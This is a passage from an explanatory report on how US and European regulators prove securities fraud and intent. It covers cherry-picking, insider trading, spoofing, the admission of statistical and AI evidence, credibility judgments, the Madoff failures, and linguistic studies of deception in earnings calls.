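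On appeal, Perkins and World Tree argued that the SEC had relied entirely on statistics and had no direct evidence of cherry-picking. The appeals court held that the SEC didn't need direct evidence. Statistics can help prove a violation if they are reliable enough to establish what the law requires, and the SEC can also prove intent with circumstantial evidence. The court did not have to decide whether Niden's figures would have been enough without the missing records and the testimony. It also deferred to the trial judge's view of the facts, as appeals courts generally do, so other judges would not have to reach the same conclusion from similar figures.

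A judge in Rhode Island rejected a statistical case for cherry-picking in *SEC v. Slocum, Gordon & Co.* (2004). Higginson noted that the judge believed the defendants' testimony that the trades followed legitimate strategies for their clients, and thought the SEC's statistics reflected those strategies. The judge also found credible an employee who had processed the paperwork for virtually every trade, and concluded that nobody could have run such a scheme without her knowledge.

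In part of the World Tree case, the SEC could prove that a statement was false without using probabilities, by comparing the firm's Form ADV with the trades. The form stated that Perkins and Gilmore would not trade in the same securities as their clients at the same time. The allocation data showed that they had, and they didn't dispute it. The SEC still had to show that the false statement mattered to investors and that the pair had the required state of mind, but both had reviewed and authorised the form.

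Perkins and World Tree had to give up $347,947 plus interest. Niden had estimated their excess profit by dividing all the first-day gains and losses in proportion among the groups, then comparing the result with what each group actually received. The three defendants also had to pay penalties totalling $540,000.

### A prediction compared with an analysis of someone's own acts

World Tree is very different from the rodeo. Niden analysed Perkins's own decisions, and the records would almost certainly have looked different if he had allocated the trades fairly. Her evidence therefore has both the causal connection Thomson wanted and the sensitivity Enoch and his colleagues wanted.

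A risk score for the same firm would have been much weaker evidence. World Tree's chief compliance officer, Gilmore, was also its chief financial officer and chief operating officer, which would have raised the firm's score in a model like Farizo's. But she could have held all three jobs at an honest firm. The score would have been a reason to examine World Tree's allocations, which could then show what Perkins had done.

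Niden admitted that she could not say which individual trades were improper. The hypothetical example has the same gap. The adviser had 38 winners when we would expect 25, and nobody can tell which 13 were the extra ones, but the excess is still strong evidence of how he was choosing. The court held that the SEC did not have to identify a specific trade to show that the fraud was connected with buying or selling securities.

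Machine learning can produce both predictions about an adviser and analysis of his conduct. If a model learns from other firms' cases that late allocations often go with fraud, and flags an adviser for allocating late, the flag is a prediction. If the same software then calculates how often that adviser's late allocations favoured his own account, it is analysing his conduct, and an expert can check the calculation against the original records. Bauguess objected to relying on the prediction alone.

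### Why trading data rarely proves insider trading

Insider trading cases also involve records of what the defendant did, so a suspicious trading history isn't like the rodeo headcount either. But much of the violation, including the breach of duty, happens outside the trading data. An order for 2,000 shares doesn't show whether the buyer acted on a tip, their own theory or a newspaper report.

Even a calculation that made luck almost impossible would not show where the information came from. In Woojae Jung's case, that took Goldman's records.

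The SEC can fail to prove insider trading even when the trader has a close tie to an insider. In *SEC v. Schvacho* (2014), it accused a man of buying shares in the staffing company Comsys using information from its chief executive, a close friend. Its evidence included the timing of the purchases and the contacts between the two men. After a trial without a jury, a federal judge in Georgia ruled for the defendant because the SEC had not proved that he had inside information. The same general combination of well-timed trading and a close personal tie made guilt 80 percent likely in the hypothetical market. The judge had also heard from the people involved, so the result doesn't show that such evidence can never be enough.

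Courts don't require a confession or a recording to find that someone traded on a tip. If someone who had never bought options spent most of their savings on them ten minutes after a call from an insider, a court might well infer that the insider had tipped them. But that inference would depend largely on the call record and the buyer's savings, neither of which is in the trading data.

Data can come closest to proving violations that the law defines by recorded acts, dates or amounts, such as filing a report late. Proving cherry-picking takes more evidence, because the SEC has to rule out lawful reasons for the pattern. In insider trading cases, the data often proves little more than that the trade happened.

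### How statistical evidence gets into a US court

A judge must admit an expert's statistics before a jury can consider them. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers expert testimony like Niden's. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case.

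Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements. Many courts had treated these requirements as questions about how much weight the testimony deserved, so a 2023 amendment wrote the standard into the rule (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Even if the testimony is admitted and the jury hears it, it may not be enough to win.

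These rules don't bind the SEC's in-house judges, but they apply to the fraud cases that *Jarkesy* moved to federal court. In the UK, the Upper Tribunal can consider evidence that a civil court would exclude.

An SEC expert who tried to present a risk score would have to answer questions about the model's labels and error rates, and about whether anyone had tested it on firms like the defendant's. Rule 404 would be another obstacle, because it generally prevents a party from using someone's past wrongs to argue that they have a bad character and acted accordingly. Past violations raise the score in the adviser model, so presenting the score could amount to making that argument. The SEC can avoid the problem by using the score to choose whom to examine and then proving the case with what examiners find.

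Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, but it is less clear what happens when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the advisory committee, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. The SEC could try something similar by having an analyst testify only that a surveillance tool had flagged the defendant's account.

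The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

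Another objection was that the rule might make it easier to introduce AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines broadly enough to include a model that predicts fraud. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The side offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

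In its draft guidance, the committee recommends that judges consider whether the training data represents the people involved in the case, whether an independent party has evaluated the system, and whether others can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, a judge should usually find it unreliable. An expert could overcome that by explaining how developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low.

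When violations are rare, a low false positive rate doesn't mean most flags are correct, so judges would have to be careful about which error rate they accept.

It is unclear whether Rule 707 will ever take effect. The revised version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to discuss whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

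By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Unless the rules change, an analysis like Niden's must satisfy Rule 702, and judges will have to decide case by case what to require of AI output offered without an expert.

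## Inferring intent from trading patterns and records

In most fraud cases, a regulator has to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, and how much it must prove depends on which law it uses. Investigators infer state of mind from what the person did, wrote and had access to.

### What scienter means

The leading American case arose from a fraud by Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, who persuaded customers to put money into "escrow" accounts that didn't exist and kept the money. The fraud came to light in 1968, when he killed himself and left a note. Nay had forbidden anyone else to open his mail, even when he was away. His customers sued the brokerage's auditor, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. They accused the auditor of "inexcusable negligence", but not of deliberate fraud.

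The plaintiffs in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) sued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US law against securities fraud, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which implements it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claim. It read words in the statute such as "manipulative" and "device" as describing deliberate conduct, so a plaintiff must prove scienter, "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud".

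The Court left open whether recklessness could be enough, and most lower courts have since accepted it. They usually define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, when the person knew of the danger or it was too obvious to miss. The SEC often alleges both knowledge and recklessness. In a 2023 complaint, it accused a drug company executive of "knowingly or recklessly" tipping off a close friend about a takeover, according to FX News Group's *SEC obtains judgments against three defendants in insider trading case*.

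*Hochfelder* was a private lawsuit. In *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what the SEC has to prove when it asks a court to stop violations. Peter Aaron was a manager at a brokerage where two salesmen were telling investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would soon sell a small car. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plans and was losing money. Its lawyer phoned Aaron twice to complain. Aaron told one of the salesmen to contact the lawyer but did nothing else to stop them.

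The Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. Under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies only to sellers, the SEC must prove scienter only for section 17(a)(1), which bans schemes to defraud. Negligence is enough under section 17(a)(2), which bans obtaining money through false or misleading statements about important facts. It is also enough under section 17(a)(3), which bans business practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer, because that wording is about the effect on investors. The Second Circuit still upheld the judgment against Aaron in *Securities And Exchange Commission v. Peter E. Aaron* because the trial judge had already found scienter.

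The SEC had to show only negligence in its Section 17(a) case against the carpet maker Interface. But Section 17(a) doesn't cover buyers, so the SEC can't use it against an insider who buys shares before good news. Some rules, such as the deadlines for ownership reports, require no particular state of mind.

### Knowledge, intent and motive

A salesman may know that Lawn-A-Mat has no plans for a car. If he mentions the car anyway to get investors to buy the shares, he intends to deceive them. If he earns a commission on each sale, he also has a motive. But a colleague who believes the car is planned earns the same commission, so the motive alone is weak evidence of which of them is lying.

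Motive is especially weak evidence in trading cases because nearly everyone who trades wants to make money. It is more useful when it explains something unusual, such as why someone took an enormous risk two days before a large debt was due. The lack of a pressing motive doesn't prove innocence either. Woojae Jung, for example, had a well-paid job at Goldman Sachs when he traded on inside information.

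To prove that someone traded illegally on a tip under US law, the SEC has to show that the insider breached a duty by passing on the information and that the recipient knew it. Someone who overhears two strangers discussing a merger on a train can therefore buy shares without breaking the law, even if they know the news is secret and intend to profit from it.

The same behaviour can suggest guilt or innocence. Suppose an executive sells $2 million of shares a month before bad news. The sale looks suspicious if it is his first in ten years, but much less so if he sells about that amount every spring to pay his taxes.

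In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges how to compare such inferences at the start of a lawsuit. Shareholders had accused the telecoms equipment maker Tellabs and its chief executive of misleading them. Under a 1995 law meant to curb abusive suits, their complaint had to contain facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter. The Court held that this inference must be "cogent" and at least as strong as any innocent one. Judges must consider all the allegations together, and a complaint can survive without alleging a motive.

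If the two inferences are equally compelling, the suit can continue. At trial, the plaintiff must show that guilt is more likely than innocence, so a tie means the plaintiff loses. The *Tellabs* test applies to complaints in private suits, so the SEC doesn't have to meet it. It could still help an SEC investigator to write down the best innocent explanation for the facts and ask whether it fits them better than the guilty one.

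### What Christopher Clark knew on December 9

In *SEC v. Christopher Clark*, Fourth Circuit judge Quattlebaum (2023) considered how much circumstantial evidence the SEC needs for an insider trading case to reach a jury. The Fourth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

Clark was a mortgage broker in Virginia. His brother-in-law, William Wright, was the corporate controller of CEB, a company that the research firm Gartner agreed to buy in January 2017. Clark began buying CEB call options on December 9, 2016, the day CEB's board decided to go ahead with negotiations. CEB's shares were then worth about $60, and the options would pay off only if the price rose above $65 or $70 within about three months. Clark spent $33,050 and made a profit of $245,230. He also told his son to make similar trades, and his son made $53,050. *SEC Takes Rare Court Loss in Insider-Trading Case*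 (Michaels, 2021) reports that regulators spotted the trading through their surveillance databases.

Nobody disputed that Wright knew about the merger by mid-December, or that Clark kept buying after that. But on appeal the SEC dropped the argument that those later purchases could make Clark liable by themselves, so its case depended on whether Wright knew by December 9. The evidence of his access was mixed. His close friend Barron Anschutz, CEB's chief accounting officer, had known since about Thanksgiving. The two talked every day and owned a vacation house together. But Anschutz testified that he told Wright only during a business trip to London, which began on December 11.

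Wright's emails suggested that he knew earlier. On November 3, one day after the board finished discussing Gartner's approach, he and Anschutz had discussed how a change in control of the company would affect their stock options. In January, Wright told recruiters in one email that he had been working on the merger on December 8, and in another that he had worked on it for "the last few months". Clark's lawyers called these claims "puffery" meant to impress employers.

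The purchases also departed from Clark's habits. He had bought CEB call options only once before, in 2008, and had otherwise bought put options, which gain value when a share price falls. To pay for the calls, he took money from his wife's retirement account, borrowed at 9 percent interest and took out a loan against his car. Before the trial, the SEC argued that for most of the options, Clark and his son were the only willing buyers in the world, according to Nixon Peabody's *SEC insider trading trial loss unlikely to change agency approach* (2022).

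There were also signs of concealment. Three days after FINRA opened an investigation, Clark and Wright spoke on the phone for 47 minutes. Wright told FINRA that they had talked only every month or two that autumn, but other evidence showed regular contact. Clark and his son told the FBI that they had never discussed their CEB trades with each other, then admitted at trial that this was false.

The trial judge, Claude Hilton, ended the case in December 2021, after the SEC presented its evidence and before the defence presented any. He relied on Anschutz's testimony about London and found no circumstantial evidence that Clark had received a tip. He saw nothing suspicious in brothers-in-law talking regularly, as Vedder Price's *Notable Recent Insider Trading Updates* notes. Clark had speculated in CEB options for years and had more assets than debts. Hilton thought Clark seemed "perfectly honest"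 apart from the lies to the FBI.

The appeals court reversed the decision and sent the case back. At that stage, a judge must draw every reasonable inference in favour of the side that would lose, and must leave questions of honesty to the jury. The jury could have believed what Wright told the recruiters. Hilton took Clark's past trading as a sign that he had always speculated, but a jury could reasonably have inferred that he had always had tips. The share price had fallen in 15 of his 18 earlier bets against CEB. In July 2015, Wright spoke to Clark within an hour of learning that CEB's results would be disappointing. Clark opened a $15,000 line of credit the next day, bought put options and made $82,880.

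Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Quattlebaum listed Clark's return of over 700 percent among the reasons for suspicion, but anyone who bought those options would have made a similar return, with or without a tip. Clark's lie to the FBI was about his son, not Wright, and an innocent person might also hide something that looked bad. The loans and the sudden switch from puts to calls are harder to explain. Clark made those choices before the public knew about the merger, and they suggest he was unusually confident.

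Trading data could show the switch and the timing, but not the loans, the emails or the lies. The court stressed that it wasn't suggesting Clark was liable. Its decision is compatible with the SEC's loss on broadly similar evidence in the Schvacho case, because the judge there had heard both sides and was deciding the facts himself. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Insider Trade Investigations Buoyed in Appeals Court Ruling* (2023) reported that the decision removed what people under investigation had seen as a point against cases built on data analysis.

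### The program that cancelled its own orders

To prove spoofing under US futures law, prosecutors have to show that the trader already intended to cancel the order when placing it. Cancelling an order later because the market moved is legal.

*United States v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) upheld the first part of this distinction and Coscia's conviction by a jury. For about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia used software to place small orders on one side of the futures market and large ones on the other. In one round of copper trading, which took about two-thirds of a second, he sold five contracts, then displayed orders to sell 184 while he bought five back at a lower price. His software placed more than 450,000 large orders, and he made $1.4 million.

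On one exchange, about 52 percent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.5 percent of his 24,814 large ones. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, while 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

Coscia replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, and that his were real orders that anyone could accept. About 124 of his 24,814 large orders (0.5 percent) did trade, which gives his reply some support. A trader who wants to trade but changes prices very quickly could in principle also have very few orders filled.

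The design of the software made that explanation much less plausible. Coscia had hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write it. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had traded completely or any part of a large order had traded. A trader who wants to sell 50 contracts should be pleased to have sold ten, but Coscia's software would then have cancelled the other 40. It had no such rule for the small orders. When asked why, Coscia said, "That's just how it was programmed."

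Park also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. This testimony explained the purpose of the design, and the rules in the software showed that the plan to cancel existed before any order reached the exchange, whereas the order data could show only what happened afterwards. Ripple thought that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that the evidence as a whole easily allowed a jury to find intent beyond reasonable doubt.

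The court also distinguished Coscia's orders from lawful ones that cancel automatically. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is canceled unless all of it can trade immediately. The trader who places it wants it to trade, whereas Coscia's software was designed to keep his orders from trading. Coscia was sentenced to three years in prison for spoofing and commodities fraud. In 2025 the same appeals court again held that spoofing can be fraud, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

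### When the law presumes intent or doesn't require it

European regulators have less to prove in civil insider dealing cases. Spector Photo Group, a Belgian company, needed shares for its employees' stock options and announced in May 2003 that it would buy some. In August one of its managers, Chris Van Raemdonck, ordered 19,773 shares at an average of €9.97. Spector then published news about its results and business plans, and by the end of the year its share price was €12.50. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and Van Raemdonck €20,000. They objected that nobody had shown they bought the shares because of the unpublished results.

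In *Spector Photo Group NV and Chris Van Raemdonck v CBFA* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that if an insider has inside information and trades in the shares it concerns, the authorities can presume that the insider used it. The court reasoned that a trade follows a series of decisions, in which the information would normally play some part. The insider must be able to rebut the presumption. The court also said that some people, such as a broker carrying out a customer's order, don't misuse inside information just by trading while they have it. It left the Belgian court to decide the case.

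Under the European Union's 2014 Market Abuse Regulation, an order that someone placed before learning inside information doesn't count as insider dealing. If the person changes or cancels the order after learning it, however, the change is presumed to be insider dealing. The presumption appears in the regulation's introduction, and the UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

The presumption concerns only whether the person used the information. The regulator still has to prove that the person had it, and the SEC struggled to prove that Clark had it on December 9. In practice, US law is partly similar. Since 2000, an SEC rule has treated a trade as "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information when trading, with a defence for trades planned before then. But the SEC must still prove scienter and a breach of duty.

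Klöhn (2010), in *The European Insider Trading Regulation after Spector Photo Group*, noted that securities laws around the world don't treat trading while holding inside information as an offence in itself, but that requiring proof of fraudulent intent might make them less effective. An insider can always claim that the information made no difference. For that reason, Kinander (2019), in *Ten Years After*, thought it reasonable to presume that an insider who trades has used the information, but argued that this presumption shouldn't apply under the EU's directive on criminal market abuse, where prosecutors should have to prove intent. He added that most modern trading decisions leave emails and other traces of the reasoning behind them, so their absence is revealing. This is probably truer of a fund with an investment committee than of someone trading on a phone.

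A person can break the European civil rules without deliberate wrongdoing. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), trading on a recommendation is insider dealing if the trader "knows or ought to know" that it comes from inside information. The regulation's definition of market manipulation also includes orders likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. This part of the definition doesn't mention intent, although a trader has a defence if the order had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice.

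Under that test, a regulator could have built a civil case on the effect of Coscia's large orders, without Park's testimony. The difference could matter more as trading software learns its own strategies. If a trader trained a program only to maximise profit and it began placing and cancelling large orders, investigators might find no instruction to place decoys. A US prosecutor would then need other evidence of intent, perhaps that the trader noticed the pattern and let it continue.

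### One trade with three histories

Suppose an accountant at a listed company buys 5,000 of its shares at $20 on Monday, June 1. On Thursday the company announces that a rival is buying it for $28 a share, which gives her a gain of $40,000. The table shows three histories that would produce this trading record, and what each set of rules would require.

| Before the trade | US insider trading law | UK and EU civil rules |
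|---|---|---|
| She read the merger papers on Friday, then decided to buy | The SEC must prove that she knew the news when she bought, breached a duty and had scienter | The regulator must prove that she had the news, and can presume that she used it |
| She gave her broker binding instructions in January, read the papers on Friday and changed nothing | She has a defence if she made the plan in good faith before she knew | Her order came before she knew, so it isn't insider dealing |
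| She never saw the papers, but a friend in the legal department told her to "buy before Thursday and don't ask why" | The SEC must prove that the friend breached a duty by tipping her, and that she knew this or, in many courts, was reckless about it | The regulator must prove that she knew, or ought to have known, that the advice came from inside information |

The friend's advice is the hardest case. She might say she thought he was just optimistic about the company's quarterly results, due on Thursday. If a court believed her but thought a sensible accountant would have realised what was going on, she could be liable in the UK and the EU. She would probably not be liable in the US, because carelessness isn't scienter and the negligence provisions of section 17(a) don't cover buyers.

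The January instructions protect her only if she does not change them. If she read the merger papers and then raised the order to 8,000 shares, she would lose the American defence, and a European regulator could presume that the increase was insider dealing.

A surveillance tool that had only the June trade would give her the same score in every row. To tell the histories apart, investigators would need the friend's message, the date of the broker's instructions, and the log showing who opened the merger papers.

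### Reading messages for intent

A language model could help to find a message such as "buy before Thursday and don't ask why", which a keyword search for "merger" or "inside information" would miss. The model can pick out the hint and link it to a purchase, and it could do this across hundreds of thousands of messages, in several languages and in traders' slang. It is much harder to establish whether the model can tell what the writer intended.

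Wright told a recruiter by email that he had been working on the merger for "the last few months". A model that also had Anschutz's testimony could flag the conflict between the two accounts and suggest that Wright knew about the merger before the London trip. That inference is reasonable, but so is the defence's claim that he was exaggerating to get a job, and the email's wording doesn't settle which is right. Investigators would learn more by checking when Wright first opened a file about the deal, or whether he exaggerated other things to recruiters.

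Testing whether a model can recognise intent is difficult because researchers need messages whose writers' intent they already know. Settlements are poor evidence of intent, since people often settle without admitting anything. Guilty pleas are better, but they may come disproportionately from cases with unusually damning messages, so a model that does well on those could still do badly on ambiguous ones. If people label the messages instead, the test measures whether the model agrees with other readers, who may all be wrong about the writer. A model's training data may also include the outcomes of famous cases such as Coscia's, in which the judgment has been public since 2017.

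Hindsight can distort the reading too. "Load up before Thursday" looks much worse to a reader who knows that a takeover followed. The takeover proves that there was a secret to leak, but it doesn't prove that the writer knew it. An investigator could ask the model to assess the message without mentioning the takeover, then see how much the answer changes when it is included. The investigator could also look for similar messages from weeks when nothing happened. If the writer tells friends to load up before every quarterly report, the message is weak evidence of inside knowledge.

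A model would be most useful if investigators asked it for the strongest guilty and innocent explanations of the messages, the messages that support each, and the records that could show which is correct. A statement that the writer "probably intended to deceive" would be much harder to use. Even a stated probability of 85 percent would mean little unless tests on comparable messages had shown that the model was well calibrated.

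Even if the model were accurate, neither it nor the investigator using it would have the authority to make a finding. Hilton was an experienced federal judge who had heard the SEC's witnesses in person, and he may have been right about Clark. The appeals court still reversed him, because at that point in the trial the decision belonged to the jury.

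## Judging whether people and documents are credible

Credibility is whether an account deserves to be believed. In the Clark case, for example, someone has to decide whether William Wright told recruiters the truth when he wrote that he had been working on his company's merger on December 8.

Reliability, consistency and a tool's confidence score are easier to measure than credibility and can be mistaken for it. Reliability is how often a source is right, but a person who is right 95 percent of the time can still lie about the one trade that matters. Consistency is whether an account fits with itself and with other accounts. Wright's two emails to recruiters are fairly consistent, but he could have exaggerated in both. A confidence score measures how strongly a tool favours one label over another. If a model scores Wright's email 0.9 for "truthful", the wording resembles the truthful examples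 in its training data, but the wording of a false statement can resemble them too.

### Who decides whom to believe

Investigators judge credibility provisionally whenever they accept an answer, ask for a document or drop a lead. A jury or trial judge makes the formal decision in a US court, and the Upper Tribunal makes it in a contested FCA case. Before that decision, the other side can cross-examine the witness about gaps in their account, their motives and their earlier statements. Documents make cross-examination much more effective, because the lawyer can check the witness's story against records the witness can no longer change, such as emails.

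Appeal courts rarely overturn these decisions. An important American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Camera Corp. v. Labor Board* (1951). A company had fired an employee who had testified in another proceeding, and there was conflicting evidence about why. The hearing examiner recommended dismissing the case, but the National Labor Relations Board overruled its examiner and ordered the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. The Court held that judges reviewing such a decision must take the examiner's findings into account, and that the weight of those findings depends largely on how much credibility matters in the case.

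In 1962 the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the reasoning that the examiner sees and hears the witnesses, while the Board and the reviewing court "look only at cold records". It added that a witness's demeanour may even persuade a tribunal that the truth is the opposite of the witness's story. But the examiner's findings don't automatically prevail. According to a 1977 appeals court decision published by Justia, judges defer to the Board on the facts but give some weight to the findings of the judge who heard the witnesses. The SEC's commissioners are in much the same position as the Board when they review a decision by one of their in-house judges.

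Deference also avoids trying every case twice, which is a good reason for it even if demeanour reveals nothing. But the argument about cold records holds only if watching people helps show whether they are lying.

### How well people detect lies

People seem to be only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to do so in real time, without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54 percent of the time, recognising 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths.

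Because people in Bond and DePaulo's review wrongly called 39 percent of truths lies, a verdict of "lying" was only about 1.2 times as likely for a liar as for an honest person. An investigator who saw a 50 percent chance that someone was lying should raise it to about 55 percent after hearing such a verdict. Bond and DePaulo noted that this effect is not trivial by the standards of social psychology, but it would be a poor basis for closing an investigation.

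Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reviewed 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. People who felt more confident were not significantly more accurate.

Observers judge people's credibility partly by how honest they look. Bond and DePaulo found that observers believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. People who are nervous or avoid eye contact tend to seem less credible. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. The cues that do distinguish liars tend to be weak, so teaching investigators to watch for better ones could have only a limited benefit.

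The people in these experiments couldn't call another witness or look at a bank statement, and those checks can be far more informative than a witness's face. The 54 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often trials reach the right answer.

### What Bernard Madoff told the SEC

SEC staff questioned Bernard Madoff repeatedly but never made the checks that would have exposed him. Madoff, a prominent New York broker who also managed money for investors, claimed to earn steady gains by buying shares and limiting the risk with options. He was actually running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The scheme lasted until he confessed in December 2008.

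The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people for *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC, 2009). He told senators in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008.

The most detailed complaint about Bernard Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a Boston options specialist, who sent versions of it to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 red flags and described a Ponzi scheme as "highly likely". Markopolos argued that nobody could earn such consistent returns and that Madoff could not be trading options in the volume he claimed.

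Others had similar doubts. A hedge fund manager told the SEC in 2003 that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns with his stated strategy. In 2004 SEC examiners found emails in which another firm's employees had worked out that the exchanges didn't trade enough options for the strategy. The employees also could not imagine who would take the other side of such large trades privately. SEC staff could check these claims against outside records, so they didn't have to decide whether the people making them seemed trustworthy.

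In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other. Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. Both teams focused on whether he was trading ahead of customers' orders. When they caught him in contradictions, they either disregarded the contradictions or asked him to explain, and they accepted his answers even when the answers seemed implausible.

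The enforcement staff who investigated Markopolos's 2005 complaint doubted it almost immediately and turned down his offers of more evidence. They focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. Madoff gave them evasive and contradictory testimony, but they accepted his explanations as plausible.

Staff had several chances to check what he told them against records he didn't control. One source was the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds shares centrally for brokers and banks and records how many each firm has. Another was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulator, which later became part of FINRA.

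| Inquiry | Outside source | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | DTC | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| First examination, 2004–05 | NASD trading data | Drafted a request but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| Second examination, 2004–05 | A firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account had no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
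| Investigation from 2006 | NASD | Learned that he had no options positions on a particular date, and took no further steps |
| Investigation from 2006 | European counterparties | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

The two replies gave staff specific questions to ask someone other than Madoff, but did not prove fraud by themselves, since he could have claimed to trade elsewhere. Kotz's outside experts concluded that the NASD data would have been enough to reveal the scheme.

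In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number. According to Benefits Canada, he thought they had found him out and was "astonished" that they didn't check it. Handing over the number may well have made him look honest. *SEC Inspector General Finds Madoff Enforcement Failures* (Hamilton, 2009) reports that Kotz considered the failure to verify the trades with an independent third party perhaps the most egregious failure. A separate SEC review found that examiners did not understand how Madoff executed, cleared and settled his supposed trades, which would have made it harder to know whom to ask.

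Kotz wrote with hindsight, but several private firms with no power to demand records had looked at the same red flags before the collapse and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise. Kotz found no evidence that staff had financial or other improper ties to Madoff that influenced their work.

The failed inquiries also made Madoff more credible. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined him, and its failure to find fraud reassured some of them.

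A records check can be much stronger evidence than an impression, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose DTC's records would fail to match the claimed holdings of 95 percent of Ponzi schemes and, because of errors or timing, 1 percent of honest firms. A mismatch would then have a likelihood ratio of 95. It would take about 25 independent verdicts of "lying", each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, to equal that. The impressions of 25 examiners who had met the same man would not be independent, because his charm could mislead all of them.

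### Words and voices in earnings calls

If people are poor at detecting lies, software might do better. Earnings calls are a natural place to test this, because executives discuss their results and answer analysts' questions in public every quarter.

*Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) analysed calls from September 2003 to May 2007. The study used 17,150 samples of chief executives' speech and 16,032 of finance chiefs' speech, each containing everything one person said on one call. Software counted words in categories that earlier research had linked to lying, such as self-references, hesitations and emotional language. The researchers then trained a model to predict from these counts which calls they had labelled deceptive.

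The labels came from restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Under the broadest of four definitions, a call was labeled deceptive if the company later restated that quarter's results and showed another warning sign, such as a late filing or a change of auditor. About 14 percent of the chief executives' samples met this definition. The two middle definitions covered accounting irregularities, with or without other problems in recording revenue and expenses. The strictest required an SEC enforcement release alleging fraud or a material misstatement, and only 1.6 percent met it.

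A restatement shows that the figures were wrong, but not that the executives who spoke about them knew. Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that the executives knew, but acknowledged that intent "may be impossible to verify".

The researchers measured performance as the chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen deceptive call above a randomly chosen truthful one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and their language-based models scored 56 to 66 percent. That was at least as good as most of the accounting-based models they tried. But under the strictest definition of deception, a model based on financial figures scored 73 percent, compared with 66 percent for the model based on finance chiefs' words.

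The researchers also compared executives with their own earlier calls, because some people always talk in a way that the models classify as deceptive. The models still did better than chance, but some cues changed. References to general knowledge, one of the main signs of deception in the original analysis, no longer predicted the label.

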